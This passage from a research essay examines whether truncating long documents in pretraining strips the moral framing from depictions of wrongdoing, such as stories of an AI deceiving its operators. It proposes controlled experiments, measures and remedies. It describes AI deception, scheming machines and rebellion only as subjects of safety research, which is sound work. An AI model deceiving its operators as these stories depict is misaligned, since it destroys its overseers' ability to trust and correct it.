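The case for an effect is strongest for long works, because most sequences cut from a novel include neither its opening nor its ending. If the author condemns the misconduct only in the last chapter, the model trains on hundreds of pages of it in sequences that contain no condemnation.

Obscure stories are also vulnerable to losing their moral. A famous novel's moral is repeated in reviews, study guides and forum threads, so a model can learn it there. A self-published story about a scheming machine may appear only once in a corpus, and if a cut removes its ending, the model has no other copy to learn it from.

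One such story is unlikely to make a visible difference by itself. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), researchers inserted a 194-token passage into one of the 256 sequences in a single batch, then compared each run with one that used the same random seed but lacked the passage. They mainly measured the model's weights and prediction loss, and they caution that their null results do not rule out an effect from a single example. Dispositions would probably change only if many obscure stories lost similar framing.

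Truncation might also affect a model's conduct even if it cut only recipes and computer programs, not stories. Ding and colleagues found that models trained on fewer truncated documents followed their context better. A model that has learned to rely less on earlier text might give less weight to any preface, including those that packing leaves intact, and to a developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. The improvement in context following was smaller with a longer context window, so this effect may also be smaller in recent models.

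### Reasons to doubt it

Most web documents are short enough that they usually keep their framing. However, stories and long articles are more likely than the average web page to exceed the context window, and the few documents that exceed it can make up a large share of the text.

Summaries and reviews often describe a deed and state its moral close together. Random cuts at 8,192 tokens would split a 500-token plot summary only about 6 per cent of the time. But a summary may cover a deception in one sentence, while the novel shows every step from the deceiver's point of view. A model might learn the moral from the summary without applying it to the novel's detailed scenes.

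Still, *Alignment Pretraining* found that short documents about specific dilemmas influenced the models' answers much more than rewritten novels did, which strengthens the objection. If the same holds for ordinary text, explicit summaries and essays may shape dispositions more than the long narratives that packing damages most.

Much of the moral framing also appears in the same passage as the wrongdoing, such as when a character objects or a liar feels guilty, and it usually remains when the document is cut. These cues help least in stories narrated by the villain, where the judgement may appear only at the end. Nobody appears to have measured how common such stories are.

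Long-context stages give a model some complete documents, though not every developer includes books among them. These stages could affect a model's dispositions out of proportion to their share of the training tokens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI only in midtraining, the last tenth of the base model's training, produced most of the benefit of adding them throughout.

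Given these objections, losing the moral framing of ordinary web pages is unlikely to have a large effect on a model's dispositions. The objections are weaker for long, obscure fiction without internal commentary, but such fiction may be too small a part of a modern corpus to matter.

### Would the effect make models worse?

Cuts remove praise for wrongdoing as well as condemnation. A fragment of a manifesto can lose a preface that calls its author a hero, and a heist story can lose the ending in which the thieves enjoy the money. In a simple model,

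net effect = s × [q × a − (1 − q) × b],

where s is the share of depictions that lose their framing and q is the share of that framing which condemns the act. Losing condemnation raises misconduct by a, and losing approval lowers it by b. If a and b are equal, packing makes the model worse only if more than half of the lost framing condemns. Nobody has measured q, a or b.

Separating a depiction of wrongdoing from its moral framing could make a model's behaviour either worse or better. A preface such as "Machines like this will always betray us" is both a condemnation of the machine and a prediction of its conduct. If a model learns more from the prediction than from the condemnation, losing the preface could improve its behaviour. Losing the ending of a horror story in which a rebellious machine wins could also improve it, because the ending gives the model an example of a successful rebellion,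 even though it may appal human readers.

### A controlled experiment

The most direct test would be to train matched models on the same documents, using concatenate-then-split for some and best-fit packing for others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a data pipeline that selects documents before splitting them and uses a seed to make the selection repeatable. Researchers could use a similar pipeline to change the packing without changing the documents. All the models should use intra-document masking so that unrelated text in the same sequence does not affect the comparison.

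Researchers would then add synthetic stories in which an AI system deceives its operators. Each 8,000-token story could contain a 1,500-token scene of deception, a 150-token judgement, and neutral plot. Best-fit packing would keep every story whole in a window of 8,192 tokens. Concatenate-then-split would separate some or all of the scene from the judgement in some stories, and would do so more often the further apart they are.

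| Tokens between scene and judgement | Average share of the scene separated by concatenate-then-split |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 500 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 34% |
| 6,000 | 82% |

The shares are the same whether the judgement comes before or after the scene. Half of the stories should place it before and half after, because losing a preface affects training differently from losing an ending. If losing the moral framing affects the model's conduct, the difference between the packing methods should grow with the distance between the scene and the judgement. A general improvement in the model's reading should not depend on where the judgement is placed.

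Training a separate model for every combination of distance and position would be expensive. Researchers could instead train one model, giving each combination its own fictional AI system with an invented name, and then ask the model to act as each system in turn. This would show whether distance matters, but measuring how the stories changed the assistant itself would require separate models.

The main comparison would use stories with the judgement 6,000 tokens away from the wrongdoing, where packing has the most effect. Each packing method would need three versions of the stories.

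| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Judgement 6,000 tokens from the scene | Whether packing changes conduct when it can remove framing |
| Judgement replaced by neutral text | How packing changes conduct when there is no framing to lose |
| Judgement repeated beside the scene | Whether nearby framing prevents the harm |

The version without a judgement is essential because best-fit packing can improve a model in other ways. If M is the rate of misconduct, researchers can estimate the effect of lost framing as

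(M_cut, judged − M_whole, judged) − (M_cut, unjudged − M_whole, unjudged).

As an invented example, suppose that when stories have distant moral judgements, models trained on cut stories misbehave 24 per cent of the time and models trained on whole stories 20 per cent. Without any judgements, the figures are 27 and 26 per cent. Cutting the stories adds 4 points with judgements and 1 point without them, so lost framing accounts for 3 of the 4 points.

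Comparing whole stories with and without judgements also gives a rough estimate of how large the packing effect could be. If deleting every judgement raised misconduct by 5 points, and the effect were proportional, separating 82 per cent of the scene from its judgement would raise it by about 4. If deletion made no difference, lost framing would be unlikely to explain any gap between the packing methods. A further set of stories that praise the deception would test whether the effect reverses, since cutting off the praise should reduce misconduct.

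### Measuring conduct instead of opinions

The models should face choices in which deception helps them complete a task, because asking about their values would not be enough. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the model that usually followed the charter and the one that usually ignored it endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. The researchers also varied how much more the rule-following choice cost, which revealed a sensitivity to price that a single test might have missed. A test of honesty could similarly vary how much a model loses by admitting a mistake.

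Sam and colleagues evaluated their models after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after further training on harmless maths problems. Testing at the same three points would show whether post-training removes an effect or only hides it. Researchers should also include a version of post-training with a few examples that explicitly favour honesty, because a few examples were enough to override the charter.

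Capability needs to be checked separately, since a model that reads better may choose the honest option more often simply because it understands the question. Researchers could pair each test of conduct with an equally difficult question that has the same format but no moral content. Sam and colleagues also measured general capability and how often models refused benign requests. The refusal rate would show whether a model avoids misconduct only by refusing to help.

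Every version needs several training runs with different random seeds. Asking one trained model the same question many times measures how much its answers vary, but not how much the outcome varies between training runs. *Learned, Then Lost* used eight seeds for each version and named a single main comparison in advance, which guards against picking whichever result looks interesting afterward.

Suppose the misconduct rate typically varies by 2 percentage points between seeds. With eight independent seeds per version, the four-way comparison would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. With three seeds, the effect would have to be about 6.5 points for the same chance of detection. Using the same seeds across versions could make smaller effects detectable by removing some of the shared variation.

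### A cheaper first test

Each full run in *Alignment Pretraining* trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens and took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Training six versions with eight seeds each would take about 960,000 GPU-hours at this scale. Starting the runs from a shared checkpoint and training only on the last 50 billion tokens would reduce this to roughly 87,000 GPU-hours, if training time is proportional to the number of tokens.

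*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows how to run such a test with even less compute. The researchers repeated the official midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, but replaced some of its 4,096-token chunks with chunks containing their own documents. A coin flip decided which document from each matched pair went into training. Because they kept the original checkpoint and data order, they could use a run that AI2, the model's developer, had already released as the control.

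The same method could isolate the effect of lost framing. Researchers would prepare shorter versions of the stories and place the judgement either in the same chunk as the scene or in a different one. The words, the number of tokens and the rest of the training data would stay the same. This would show whether separation itself matters, though it would not measure the general effect of packing. AI2 released runs with three random seeds, which would give a first estimate of the natural variation between runs.

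Another test would need only one model. Researchers could randomly choose which stories to separate from their moral framing and which to keep intact, then train the model on all of them. After training, they could ask it to continue scenes about characters from both groups and compare how it portrays them. Thousands of stories would provide thousands of observations from a single training run. A difference between the groups would show that separation changes what the model learns about those characters, but not whether it changes how the model behaves as an assistant.

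A billion-parameter model could easily produce a misleading null result. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that midtraining did not affect the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount tested, up to 50 million tokens. Any small test should therefore include stories about consistently honest AI systems. If those stories don't change the model's behaviour, the experiment is too weak to show whether packing matters.

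### Remedies that carry framing into fragments

Developers could try several inexpensive remedies without waiting for such an experiment. None of the first three in the table appears to have been tested for its effect on a model's dispositions.

| Remedy | Framing it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit packing | All framing in documents that fit in the window | Almost none |
| Cutting at scene boundaries | Comments and consequences within a scene | Finding the boundaries |
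| A short description in every fragment | A summary of distant framing, even in a long book | Writing the descriptions |
| Rewriting the text | Framing close to each sensitive idea | Rewriting with a language model, and losing the original wording |

Best-fit packing is the obvious place to start because it also improves context following. It helps little with novels, which developers still have to cut.

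Cutting at scene boundaries would keep more of the framing within those novels. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* reports splitting long documents between sentences, paragraphs or sections, but scenes are harder to find automatically. Freeburg used a simple detector for short, isolated lines without normal closing punctuation. It found only 4 of the 141 chapter headings in *Moby-Dick*, because headings such as "CHAPTER 1. Loomings." end in a full stop. The book's chapters average about 2,000 tokens, so four would usually fit in an 8,192-token window. However, its longest stretch without a heading is 10,595 tokens, so developers would have to split that stretch somewhere else.

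A short description at the start of each fragment could supply moral framing from distant parts of the document, which splitting at scene boundaries can't preserve. For example, each fragment of the scheming-machine story could begin, "The machine is deceiving its operators, who later discover the scheme and shut it down." A 40-token description would take up about 0.5 per cent of an 8,192-token sequence.

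Researchers have tried this labelling method with other labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, they split each long document into sequences and put the same web address, quality score or topic label before each sequence. They left the label empty in 10 per cent of cases so that the model could also work without it, and did not train the model to predict the label.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) put a finely graded quality score before each training sequence, and the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the results of 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Scores rounded to whole numbers had no noticeable effect. A specific description of who deceives whom might likewise help more than a general warning about "deception", although the experiment measured knowledge and reasoning rather than conduct.

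Fan and colleagues also trained models to predict labels placed after the text. With detailed topic labels or rounded quality scores, the models matched the result of ordinary training after 80 billion tokens. A moral description could be placed after a document in the same way to replace a missing ending. It would not affect the model's predictions of the deception, but it would train the model to judge what it had just processed.

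Training with labels can make a model perform worse when the labels are absent. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tested models on artificial languages, with labels hidden in half of the training examples. Given the first five symbols of a string, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 per cent of the time, while one trained with the most detailed labels never did. With 25 symbols, both succeeded about 82 to 83 per cent of the time. A model that relied on moral descriptions might similarly struggle to recognise wrongdoing from a short prompt. A label could also trigger the conduct it describes, as inoculating instructions sometimes do.

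*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* provides some encouraging evidence, as adding suitable labels to prompts reduced harmful outputs from models trained with web addresses. The paper did not study how the labels interacted with post-training.

The evidence on safety is most direct for rewriting. Maini and colleagues added their measures one at a time and counted how often harmful requests succeeded after further training on maths problems.

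| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education texts | 20.0% |

Adding the rewritten text to the safest text reduced the rate by about 10 points, so explaining harmful material worked better than removing it. The rewriting also changed the material, so the result does not isolate the effect of framing. Developers who want to keep a novel's original words could add a description to each fragment and compare its effect with that of a neutral description of the same length.
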